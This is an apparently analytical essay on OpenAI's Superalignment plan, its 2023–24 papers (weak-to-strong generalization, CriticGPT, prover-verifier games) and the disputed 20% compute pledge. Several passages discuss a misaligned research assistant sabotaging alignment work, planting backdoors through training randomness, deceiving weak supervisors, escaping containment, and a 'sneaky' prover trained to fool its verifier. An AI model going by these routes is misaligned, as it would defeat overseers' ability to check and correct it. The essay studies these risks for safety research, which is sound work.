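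Checking a sample also tells people about the rest only if the rest is similar. In 2022 Leike wanted to rely on nothing beyond that similarity. He said a developer who relied mainly on a model's ability to generalize, without evaluating what it did, would be "flying blind". By July 2023 he had become more interested in generalization, partly because Sutskever kept asking what researchers could say about tasks that nobody supervises. OpenAI still warned in a footnote to the announcement that models might not keep generalizing well during deployment. The team's experiments on this question were a sensible response, but they used existing datasets and models of different sizes, so OpenAI could have run them without releasing anything.

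OpenAI's division of work weakened the connection further. Other teams handled the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so the people who saw the most of what users did were mostly not the people trying to build an automated researcher. The main connection Leike described was GPT-5. Even that would have been a limited test, because a technique can improve a model on everything people can check and still fail on the rest.

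Leike accepted much of this. He compared aligning current models to playing a game on easy mode, where losing is a reason to expect defeat on hard mode but winning doesn't guarantee victory there. OpenAI's early measurements of the discriminator-critique gap, the difference between the flaws a model could detect and the flaws it reported, illustrate this. The gap was surprisingly small, and his colleagues struggled to construct a clean case of a large one, which was good news about existing models. But the gap did not shrink as models got larger, so the trend gave no reason to expect it to disappear before models became superhuman.

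When OpenAI announced the team, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the resources in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. His doubt has held up as far as public use is concerned. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers were still working on an easier version of the problem, because they could read and understand what their models produced. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that nobody had yet seen how well current methods would work on systems smarter than humans.

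### When to stop, and when to hand over

A company that follows this plan has to decide whether each model is safe to release and whether it is safe to use for alignment research. OpenAI's founding texts contain no rule for either decision.

Altman wrote for OpenAI that there should be public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release, or withdraw it from use. He thought it might at some point be important for outsiders to review systems before training began, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute they used. He did not propose any such standard himself or give any figures.

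OpenAI promised to validate its automated researcher and stress-test its methods, but it did not state what result would be good enough to hand research over to it. Leike wrote that developers must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, and cannot instead ask critics to show what has changed since the last one. He also suggested to Filan that researchers measure how good a model is at deceiving people, or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how much it helps alignment research. That is a reasonable way to frame the decision, but he did not say what level of dangerous abilities would be too high, or how much help would justify the risk.

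The absence of a rule matters most when the evidence is unclear. Leike gave Filan the example of a company that could earn a billion dollars a week by releasing a model. The model is probably aligned, but a few experts are worried, so the company waits a week. Their further tests are inconclusive, and they ask for more time. Each additional week costs the company another billion. Leike found this more worrying than a model that everyone agreed was misaligned, since nobody would release that one. Filan pointed out that waiting could also set back safety if it kept the company from using the model for alignment research, and Leike agreed.

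If the company relies on products for money and on models for research, it has two reasons to go ahead. Leike's answer was to get much better at measuring alignment, and he wanted independent auditors because his own team belonged to OpenAI. Better measurement would certainly make inconclusive results rarer, but it does not settle what to do when they occur, which is the case he was worried about. Altman pointed to two other protections: a cap on shareholders' returns, and a nonprofit that governed the company and could override its for-profit interests. These might give someone the power to turn down a billion dollars a week, but they do not specify when that person should use it.

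### Whether research assistants would speed up capabilities first

Critics of the plan worried that an assistant good enough to help with alignment would be at least as good at making AI more capable. Leike had conceded this risk in his March 2022 essay. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* and later interviews, he gave several reasons for thinking that alignment could still benefit more.

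He told Filan that the capabilities community was already much larger than the alignment community, so if automation helped both equally, alignment would gain much more. Whether this is true depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 30 people work on alignment and 300 on capabilities.

| Situation | Alignment researchers, or equivalent | Capabilities researchers, or equivalent | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
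| Before automation | 30 | 300 | 0.10 |
| AI makes everyone 10 times as productive | 300 | 3,000 | 0.10 |
| Each field gets 1,000 AI researchers | 1,030 | 1,300 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 AI researchers, a fifth of them for alignment | 430 | 1,900 | 0.23 |

If AI multiplies everyone's output by the same factor, the ratio of alignment research to capabilities research stays the same. Alignment research catches up only if AI labour is divided more evenly between the two fields than human labour is. Leike's argument can therefore work, but it depends on the company that owns the chips choosing to divide the labour that way. Even then, capabilities research moves much faster than before, which leaves less calendar time for any work that automation can't speed up.

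Leike wrote that once AI could do the research, a company could move compute from capabilities to alignment whenever its alignment methods were falling short. He thought it would be much easier to ask for more resources than to ask colleagues to stop doing something they were excited about. He was probably right, but a company can move the compute back just as easily, for example when a competitor releases a better model. Leike expected developers to invest in alignment because each of them would want its AGI to be aligned with it. But developers also want to make money and to build AGI first, and he did not explain why their interest in alignment would outweigh these goals.

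Leike also replied that researchers could automate the tasks that help alignment more than capabilities. He thought alignment researchers could become much more effective just by choosing better projects, but added that choosing projects was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to a model he was not sure was aligned. Researchers should therefore wait longest to accept the help that would favour alignment most. In the meantime, they would mostly use AI to write code and run experiments, which capabilities teams also need.

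Leike also considered the possibility that research speed matters little because compute drives most AI progress. Past trends suggested that the compute used in AI had doubled about every 3.4 months and efficiency only every 16 months. At those rates, compute grows 26-fold in the time it takes efficiency to double. Leike gave this possibility little weight because the trend might end or someone might discover a much better design for AI models. He was right to do so, because past growth rates under human researchers are weak evidence of what a very large automated workforce could discover.

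### The danger of the first useful assistant

OpenAI had listed as one of the plan's limitations that the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use. Leike associated a strong version of this objection with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of catastrophe from superintelligent AI. On this view, good alignment research requires a general ability to plan creatively towards goals, and a system with that ability could also plan against its makers. Filan asked Leike a related question about what would be left for such a capable system to solve if humans already knew how to align it.

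Leike answered Filan that a roughly human-level researcher still leaves the problem of its more capable successors. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he replied to MIRI's argument with a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. A separate program checks every proof, so people would not have to trust the prover. The prover would speed up the mathematical parts of alignment research and help find security flaws in software. The example shows that AI can be both useful and fairly safe. But the prover is far from a system that does 99% of the research. Someone would still have to work out which theorem, if true, would mean that a model is aligned, and for now that is a large part of the difficulty.

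Leike suggested that developers could restrict a broader assistant by removing some of its knowledge of biology, physics or human society, keeping it off the internet, and giving it no lasting memory or ability to run arbitrary code. He admitted that these measures would not contain a very smart system that tried to break out, but said they would increase the safety margin for a while. The restriction on code looks especially hard to keep, because Leike also wanted AI to implement and run experiments.

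These restrictions make a model less useful, and alignment researchers call such a loss of performance an alignment tax. An internal automated researcher can tolerate this loss better than a product can. Suppose a model writes a program that only works if a certain large number is prime, and it has no proof of this, only something like an intuition. A second model points out that the proof is missing, so the researchers discard the program, even though the number may well be prime, and use a slower program that they can check. A chatbot that did this would lose customers, but an automated researcher does not have to compete in the market. The real alternative to it, Leike told Filan, is to hire more people, which does not scale well.

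This is one of his better replies, because researchers can tolerate an assistant that wastes half its work if they can run thousands of copies of it. But the reply covers only competition between products, not between developers. If restrictions make alignment research take twice as long while a rival uses an unrestricted assistant to build stronger models, the careful company may run out of time. How much delay it can accept depends partly on how far ahead it is.

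The restrictions also don't stop an assistant from sabotaging the research itself. Leike recognised that a misaligned assistant could try to gain power without internet access if its makers followed its advice when building the next model. For example, he noted that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that they can exploit later. A reviewer who has never heard of this attack will not see anything wrong in the training code. Reviewers who suspect that code is malicious also can't simply run it to find out. Leike thought it might then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw, in which case the assistant would have saved them no work.

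Public release offers little protection against flaws in an automated researcher, which would work inside the company, possibly well before the public could use any version of it. Customers could find problems in earlier models, but by the time they could find any in the researcher itself, it might already have helped design its successor.

Experience since then supports Leike more than the strongest form of the objection, because models began to help usefully with research before any became uncontrollable. He reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's models were already doing much of his team's routine research, and that the path to an automated researcher looked like a series of small improvements, so safeguards could improve along with the models. It is still an open question whether a system that does nearly all of the research, including the parts people find hardest to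 judge, will also arrive before uncontrollable ones.

### Release and the race between developers

Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. A successful release shows other companies what is possible and what customers will pay for. If they respond by hurrying, society gets less of the time that gradual release was supposed to provide, even if every release is safe.

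Besides promising to change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, OpenAI had a clause in its Charter about assisting other organisations instead of racing with them in the late stages of AGI development. Altman also thought that developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Both address a race near the end of development but offer little against one that starts years earlier, when no company would describe its own work as late-stage.

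Nate Soares of MIRI commented on a draft of Altman's post. He liked the Charter clause but found the sentence about changing plans too vague to understand, and asked Altman to spell it out. In the published version, Altman specified that he meant the plans for continuous deployment, but not what would trigger the change.

Soares's main criticism was that release would not bring the intended benefits. He expected AI to change sharply at some point, whatever developers had released before, and he did not think releasing weak systems would help with a problem that humanity had only one chance to get right. The policy looked to him like a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making models more capable. He thought developers could learn from the models they already had by studying how they worked inside, and that if progress in capabilities stopped, there would be many years' worth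 of alignment work to catch up on.

Altman did not elaborate on his sentence about the gradual transition, but the post does give a partial answer. It argues that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is a good argument for giving alignment researchers access to strong models, but a much weaker one for selling those models to the public. For instance, OpenAI needed GPT-4 for its attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2, but it could have done that work without selling access to GPT-4.

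A better defence of release is that one company may achieve little by holding back. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI published the full model. If competitors will build similar systems anyway, withholding a model gains OpenAI only a short delay, and it loses the lessons from release. But then OpenAI also cannot slow the race much by releasing carefully. That would take the coordination Altman mentioned, and he did not say how developers would arrange it.

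### A fast researcher and a slow takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Altman wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. Five months later, OpenAI set up a team whose goal was to do alignment research many times faster than humans can. Filan asked Leike whether making the alignment team effectively 10 or 100 times larger would feed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

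Leike replied that "it really has to", arguing that there could be no such process without also improving alignment a lot. It is hard to dispute that a safe process would require this, but the claim seems too strong as a prediction, because an AI system could make its successors more capable without improving their alignment. Leike compared the fast takeoff he was preparing for to projects in which AI learned to play Go, Dota or StarCraft and improved a lot from one week to the next, a pace that only automated researchers could keep up with.

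On this reading, OpenAI was hoping for a slow takeoff and preparing for a fast one, and the two are compatible. But the preparation may help cause a fast takeoff, because work that makes models more trustworthy also makes them more useful. Leike told Wiblin that his team did not want to hasten automated machine learning research. Yet RLHF was an alignment method, and by Leike's own account it greatly increased the commercial value of language models. An assistant that researchers can trust with long experiments would be valuable to a capabilities team for the same reasons.

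The two parts of the plan also need different amounts of time. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages and learning from each one. If automated researchers did 1,000 years of work a week, the low end of what Leike had in mind, they would do 39,000 years' worth in that time. A company with such researchers could hold them back while the public tried each new model, or let them continue without waiting for the public's findings. Altman's wish to slow down at critical moments suggests holding them back, while Leike's wish to keep pace with a fast takeoff suggests letting them continue.

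## July 2023 to mid-2024: what the Superalignment team found

The Superalignment team published its first paper in December 2023, five months after OpenAI announced the team. Two more studies by its members came out in June and July 2024, shortly after OpenAI dissolved it. All three deal mainly with the plan's training step, which was to find a way to train a model on work that people cannot judge well.

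### A small model in place of a human supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the December paper by Collin Burns and eleven colleagues, was the team's main work on how models generalize. Since no superintelligence exists yet, the researchers had a small language model supervise a much larger one. The small model makes mistakes that the large one could avoid, as a human would when grading a superintelligence. But the researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure what the large model learned.

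Ordinary training pushes the large model to give the same answers as its supervisor, including the wrong ones, so it is not obvious that the model should do better. The researchers hoped it would because of what it had learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code has probably already learned most of what it takes to tell whether code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which task the model should apply that skill to.

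For each task, the researchers trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called its score the strong ceiling.

Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

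$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling score} - \text{weak score}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between the other two, so its PGR is 50%. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero. A student with a high PGR can still make a lot of errors. With a PGR of 80%, this student would get 16 of every hundred answers wrong, compared with 10 for the ceiling model.

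Researchers can calculate PGR only on tasks for which they have the correct answers, so they can use it to choose a method in advance but couldn't use it to check whether the method had worked on a superintelligence. Because PGR gives every idea a single score that a computer can calculate, it is convenient for research by AI agents, an approach others tried in 2026.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, without RLHF. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

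### Language, chess and human preferences

For the first group of tasks, the researchers turned 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions. The students did well on these, with a PGR above 20% even when the gap between the two models was very wide, and often above 50% for the largest students.

In the chess task, models had to find the best next move given the moves of a game so far. When the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, the PGR could exceed 40%. With the smallest supervisors it was close to zero, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student got larger. Some large students even played worse after weak supervision than before it, when their only chess training was the games in their pretraining data.

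The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater would prefer, using the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. If a small reward model predicted 60% of the raters' choices and a large one could reach 70%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 61%.

This is the most important of the three results for the plan, because in RLHF the reward model stands in for human judgement. The researchers concluded that RLHF without further work would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Even the 10% may overstate the result, since they measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences. They did not train a language model against it, which is when a model starts to exploit its reward model's errors.

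### Three ways to improve the student

The researchers' best method for the language tasks allowed the student to disagree with its supervisor. They called it an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and theirs was

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of "yes" that the student gives for question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much the student's own answer counts. It rose from zero to its maximum (0.75 for the largest students) over the first fifth of training, so that the student began by learning from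 its supervisor.

Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 30% and the student puts it at 80%, which rounds to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the formula amounts to training the student towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 30%, which would change its answer to "no" even though "yes" may well be right.

This raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. According to OpenAI's summary of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When student and supervisor were closer in size, the method was slightly worse than ordinary training. The method is also practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, because the researchers set the threshold so that half of the answers would round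 to "yes".

The method works only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor. That seems reasonable for a model with no aim beyond the task. If a model were trying to mislead its supervisor, the method would strengthen its false answers. The researchers based their plan on the assumption that pretrained models would not be deceptive in this way, but they did not consider that safe to assume by default.

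For chess, the team used a chain of models of increasing size. The smallest labelled puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This is a simple version of Leike's proposal to align each model with the help of the one before it. The chain clearly improved the results on chess, especially for large student models, but early experiments showed only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

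I think this is only limited evidence about the larger plan, because the models in the chess experiment passed on only labels, not research. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that small steps are enough by themselves.

Reward modelling improved when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers the raters had preferred. This added about 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR. They raised it to between 30% and 40% by also stopping the training at the best moment, but to find that moment they had to look at the correct answers, which nobody supervising a superintelligence could do.

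### Why the analogy may fail

The researchers had two main reasons to think their results were too optimistic. One is that a superhuman model may be much better at imitating people than their large models were at imitating small ones. In their experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less. But developers train models on vast amounts of human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes.

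To test how much this matters, the researchers made the supervisor's answers trivially easy to copy. They added the supervisor's answer to the end of every question, in a form such as "I think this is correct", and then asked the student for its own answer. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to under 5% with the confidence loss. The gains in the main experiments therefore depended heavily on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

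Other tests support this. When the researchers made the wrong labels random, students learned to ignore them and were much more accurate than the labels they had trained on. When the researchers put all the errors on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster. Human errors, such as the preference of ChatGPT's trainers for long answers, are often just as easy to learn.

When the gap between the models was wide, the student often improved early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the supervisor's errors, even before it had seen all the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later supported this with theory, deriving limits on the student's error and concluding that the supervisor has to be good and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

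The researchers also worried about pretraining. The large models had probably read human answers to questions much like those in the tests, so the supervisor only had to bring out something that people had already written down. Such text may not exist for abilities that no human has. One experiment avoided this problem by using an old image classifier to supervise newer vision models that had learned from unlabelled images. The newer models recovered about half of the gap. That is encouraging, but people can recognise objects in photographs and check the answers themselves.

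The paper described how its methods might fit into OpenAI's plan. Researchers could use weak labels to bring out a strong model's ability to recognise, say, honest statements or insecure code, and use that ability to align the first automated researcher. The team expected this automated researcher to be superhuman in some important ways, so RLHF would probably not be enough to align it. They also assumed that AI would improve gradually and that a moderately superhuman model would be able to finish the work. They suggested that such a model might be ahead of humans by, for example, a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, which was well within the range of their experiments.

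On the day the paper came out, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for outside research. It offered laboratories, nonprofits and individuals $100,000 to $2 million each, and graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000.

### AI critics for human raters

The confidence loss is meant to get more out of the student despite a weak supervisor, while scalable oversight is meant to make the supervisor stronger. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested scalable oversight on computer code, partly because an automated alignment researcher would have to do a lot of programming. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and a program and writes comments on the program's errors.

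To train a critic, the team needed programs with known flaws. It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors could test bugs on an existing critic, and the team asked them to use only those it missed at least one time in three. They then ranked several model-written critiques of the altered program alongside their own description. Since they had inserted the bug themselves, they could easily see which critiques identified it. The rest of the method was ordinary RLHF.

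The team compared CriticGPT with reasonably qualified contractors. They came from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers, typically reported five years of Python programming experience, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught far more of the planted bugs, and other contractors preferred its critiques to human ones over 80% of the time. Even ChatGPT without special training caught many more of the bugs than the people did.

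Planted bugs are not the same as the ones models produce, so the researchers also used programs in which an earlier rater had found a real mistake. The results there were positive but weaker:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often contractors preferred the first |
| --- | --- |
| CriticGPT against a person | 63% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 63% |

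People working with CriticGPT were no more likely to beat an unaided person than CriticGPT was alone, and their critiques were no more complete than its own. They mainly helped by deleting some of its false claims.

CriticGPT invented quite a few bugs and complained about trivial things, less often than ChatGPT did but much more often than people. In one example, a program meant to open only files inside a folder called "safedir" checked whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that this was insecure because a folder called "safedir2" would also pass the check, but it then exaggerated several minor issues in the same program. A rater who can't tell the two kinds of comment apart may mark down good code, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that trainers sometimes made mistakes after reading an invented bug.

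The researchers found that critics which invent more bugs also catch more real ones, and they built a way to adjust the balance. For each program, the system generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each of them. Take a critique with a score of 1 and four comments, and another with a score of 1.8 and two comments. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the longer one wins by 3 to 2.8, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ the shorter one wins by 2.4 to 2.2.

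The team didn't know which setting was best for training ChatGPT, because it was too expensive to collect ratings and train a model separately for each one. For the same reason, it never tested whether a model trained with the critic's help would write better code. The team assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better training, but noted that critics might introduce consistent biases.

CriticGPT was useful beyond code. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which contained no code. When it flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and 24% of the time they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's contribution, since the 24% comes only from answers it had already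 flagged. But it suggests that ChatGPT's training data contained a fair number of errors that human raters had missed.

### Where the critics did not help

The least encouraging result, reported in the paper's appendix, is that critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult programming problems. Contractors saw one correct and one wrong solution, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The researchers suspected that the critiques didn't help because they had generated many attempts to get one correct solution but used only a single critique of each. They had also used an early critic without the search method, so a better one might have helped more. Even so, this experiment is closer to the problem Superalignment was meant to solve than the tests on short ChatGPT answers, because the contractors did struggle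 to judge the work.

Another experiment undermined one of Leike's proposed safety checks, the discriminator-critique gap, which is the difference between the flaws a model can detect and those it reports. McAleese and colleagues trained a detector to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. In the tenth of cases where the detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The detector was evidently missing flaws that a similar model could describe, so it could not measure everything the model was able to find. The team left the question to future work.

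The critics were also only the first round of recursive reward modelling. The researchers did not know when a second would be appropriate, or whether critiques would work for the method at all.

### Answers that are easier to check

Another way to help a human supervisor is to train the model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by showing why this might be necessary. They trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for the final answer. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

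The researchers then set up a game between two models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it is "helpful" and with wrong solutions when it is "sneaky". After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on data that includes the latest solutions of both kinds, and then train the prover against it.

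In the ideal case, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and no sneaky prover of the same kind can get a wrong one accepted (soundness). The researchers proved that a version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. But the proof allows provers that no real language model could match, so in practice the researchers aimed for an approximation.

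Over several rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and by the end people could judge its solutions as accurately as those of the original model. This is useful because the training involved no human judgement of readability, yet solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, although this came from a pilot study that the researchers described as potentially flawed.

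The helpful prover's solutions were easier to read, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for the reader, an approach that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* later took up. They also suggested this for safety, because training a model to make its reasoning look good might encourage it to hide what it is really doing.

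The game also depended on the relative size of the two models, and worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but thought that a verifier might simply be too weak for the task. If so, people could also be too weak to check a superintelligence's work.

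The larger obstacle is that the method requires a way to tell which solutions are correct. Every problem in the study came with an answer that a computer could check. An automated alignment researcher would mostly be useful for questions without such answers, and the study did not test whether a model that learns to write clearly about school maths also writes clearly about those questions.

### The rest of the pipeline

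The team had planned to train a model, validate it, and then stress-test its own methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. The sneaky prover is a small example of such a stress test, since the researchers trained a model to deceive and checked whether their verifier would detect it. But the model deceived only by giving wrong answers to maths problems. Testing the whole pipeline would have required an automated researcher, and the team ended before one existed.

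CriticGPT was the part of the work that came closest to OpenAI's products. In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was starting to integrate similar models into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers, and that it planned to expand the work. The confidence loss did not work on ChatGPT's preference data, so it was not ready for use in the products. Leike continued the research agenda at Anthropic, where he co-leads a team that works on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization to align an automated alignment researcher.

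## The promise of 20 percent of compute

The Superalignment team's plan depended heavily on how much compute it would get. In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it dissolved the team, and people who knew the team's work told a reporter that the team had never received anything close to that. The wording of the promise makes it harder to show that OpenAI broke it, because on some readings 5%, or even 1%, of the company's compute in the first year would have been enough.

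### What the sentence covers

OpenAI made the promise twice in the same announcement. At the top, it wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it would dedicate the compute over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

The words "to date" limit the promise to what OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, so chips it bought or rented later don't count. The Decoder, an AI news site, correctly reported the promise as "20% of today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include everything the company would buy until 2027. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, later described a pledge of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, with no cutoff date.

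Leike used the same shorthand, tweeting that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research up to then. The field was so small that this may well have been true even if OpenAI meant one of the smaller amounts. But the shorthand helped people remember a bigger promise than OpenAI had made.

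"Secured" is vague too. OpenAI got much of its computing power through deals with Microsoft, so the word could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it could also include capacity that a supplier had agreed to provide later. The announcement did not include the number of chips, so nobody outside the company could work out how many a fifth would be.

The schedule is less clear than the base. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023. It could set aside 2,000 of them for alignment throughout the four years. Or it could take the amount of work 2,000 chips do in one year and spread it over the four years, which would require only 500 chips. Either way, OpenAI could say it had dedicated a fifth of its compute.

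The team itself apparently didn't know which was right. A source told Kahn, for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

Most people thought the compute was promised to the Superalignment team, which is the natural way to read the top of the announcement. The longer version describes the team as OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but also allows for other teams to contribute. If another team used Superalignment's oversight methods to train a new model, for example, OpenAI could reasonably count some of that compute toward the 20 percent.

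The promise could not reasonably cover everything that makes a chatbot safer, because OpenAI wrote that the new team's work came on top of the company's existing work on current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. AIwire wrongly reported that the team would focus on improving the safety of current models.

### How much the readings differ

An invented example shows how much depends on these details. Let $C$ be the amount of computing that a company's chips could do in a year when it made the promise. Its capacity doubles every year, so over four years it has

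$$C + 2C + 4C + 8C = 15C$$

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 15C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of all compute, old and new | 0.2C | 0.4C | 0.8C | 1.6C | 3C | 20% |
| A fifth of the original holdings every year | 0.2C | 0.2C | 0.2C | 0.2C | 0.8C | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's original capacity, spread evenly | 0.05C | 0.05C | 0.05C | 0.05C | 0.2C | 1.3% |
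| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 0.01C | 0.01C | 0.01C | 0.17C | 0.2C | 1.3% |

The amounts of compute that OpenAI's wording allows differ by a factor of four. The wording rules out the popular version of the promise, a fifth of all compute, which is 15 times as large as the smallest version.

Most of the shrinkage comes from growth. If the company's capacity stayed the same for four years, a fifth of the original holdings every year would be a fifth of the four-year total. If capacity tripled every year, the total would be 40C and the same chips would make up 2% of it. A promise based on past holdings therefore takes a smaller share of a company's compute the faster the company grows, although faster growth leaves less time to solve alignment.

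Saving most of the compute for the last year has some justification. Leike's timetable left that year for using the automated researcher, and running many copies of it would take far more compute than the early experiments. But the team couldn't run an automated researcher until the early experiments had worked. This schedule also makes the promise almost impossible to check, because a company that uses almost no compute for three years can say it will provide the rest later.

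### What the team received

In May 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved the team, Kahn published the accounts of six people familiar with its work. All six said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received far less through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

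The team kept asking for more compute and being refused, while its total stayed far below the promised level. This makes it hard to argue in OpenAI's defense that the team had no use for more, even though about 25 people might well struggle to keep a fifth of a large AI company's chips busy in their first year. One source said the team did carry out some research, such as the weak-to-strong experiments, but that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

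The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Five sources supported this and said the problems got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and the company then took him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, played no part in directing the team after that. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

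Both accounts could be true, since a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse. But if the team was short of compute while Sutskever was still there, the board crisis explains only part of the problem. Without an agreed amount of compute, the team had to argue for it again every quarter, which would have been difficult for any research group competing for it with a product as successful as ChatGPT.

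These accounts are limited evidence. The sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or OpenAI equity, and Kahn published no budget figures. The sources may also have interpreted the 20% in different ways. But all six said the team got much less, and OpenAI did not dispute this when it defended the pledge two months later.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter dated 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024), five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage was.

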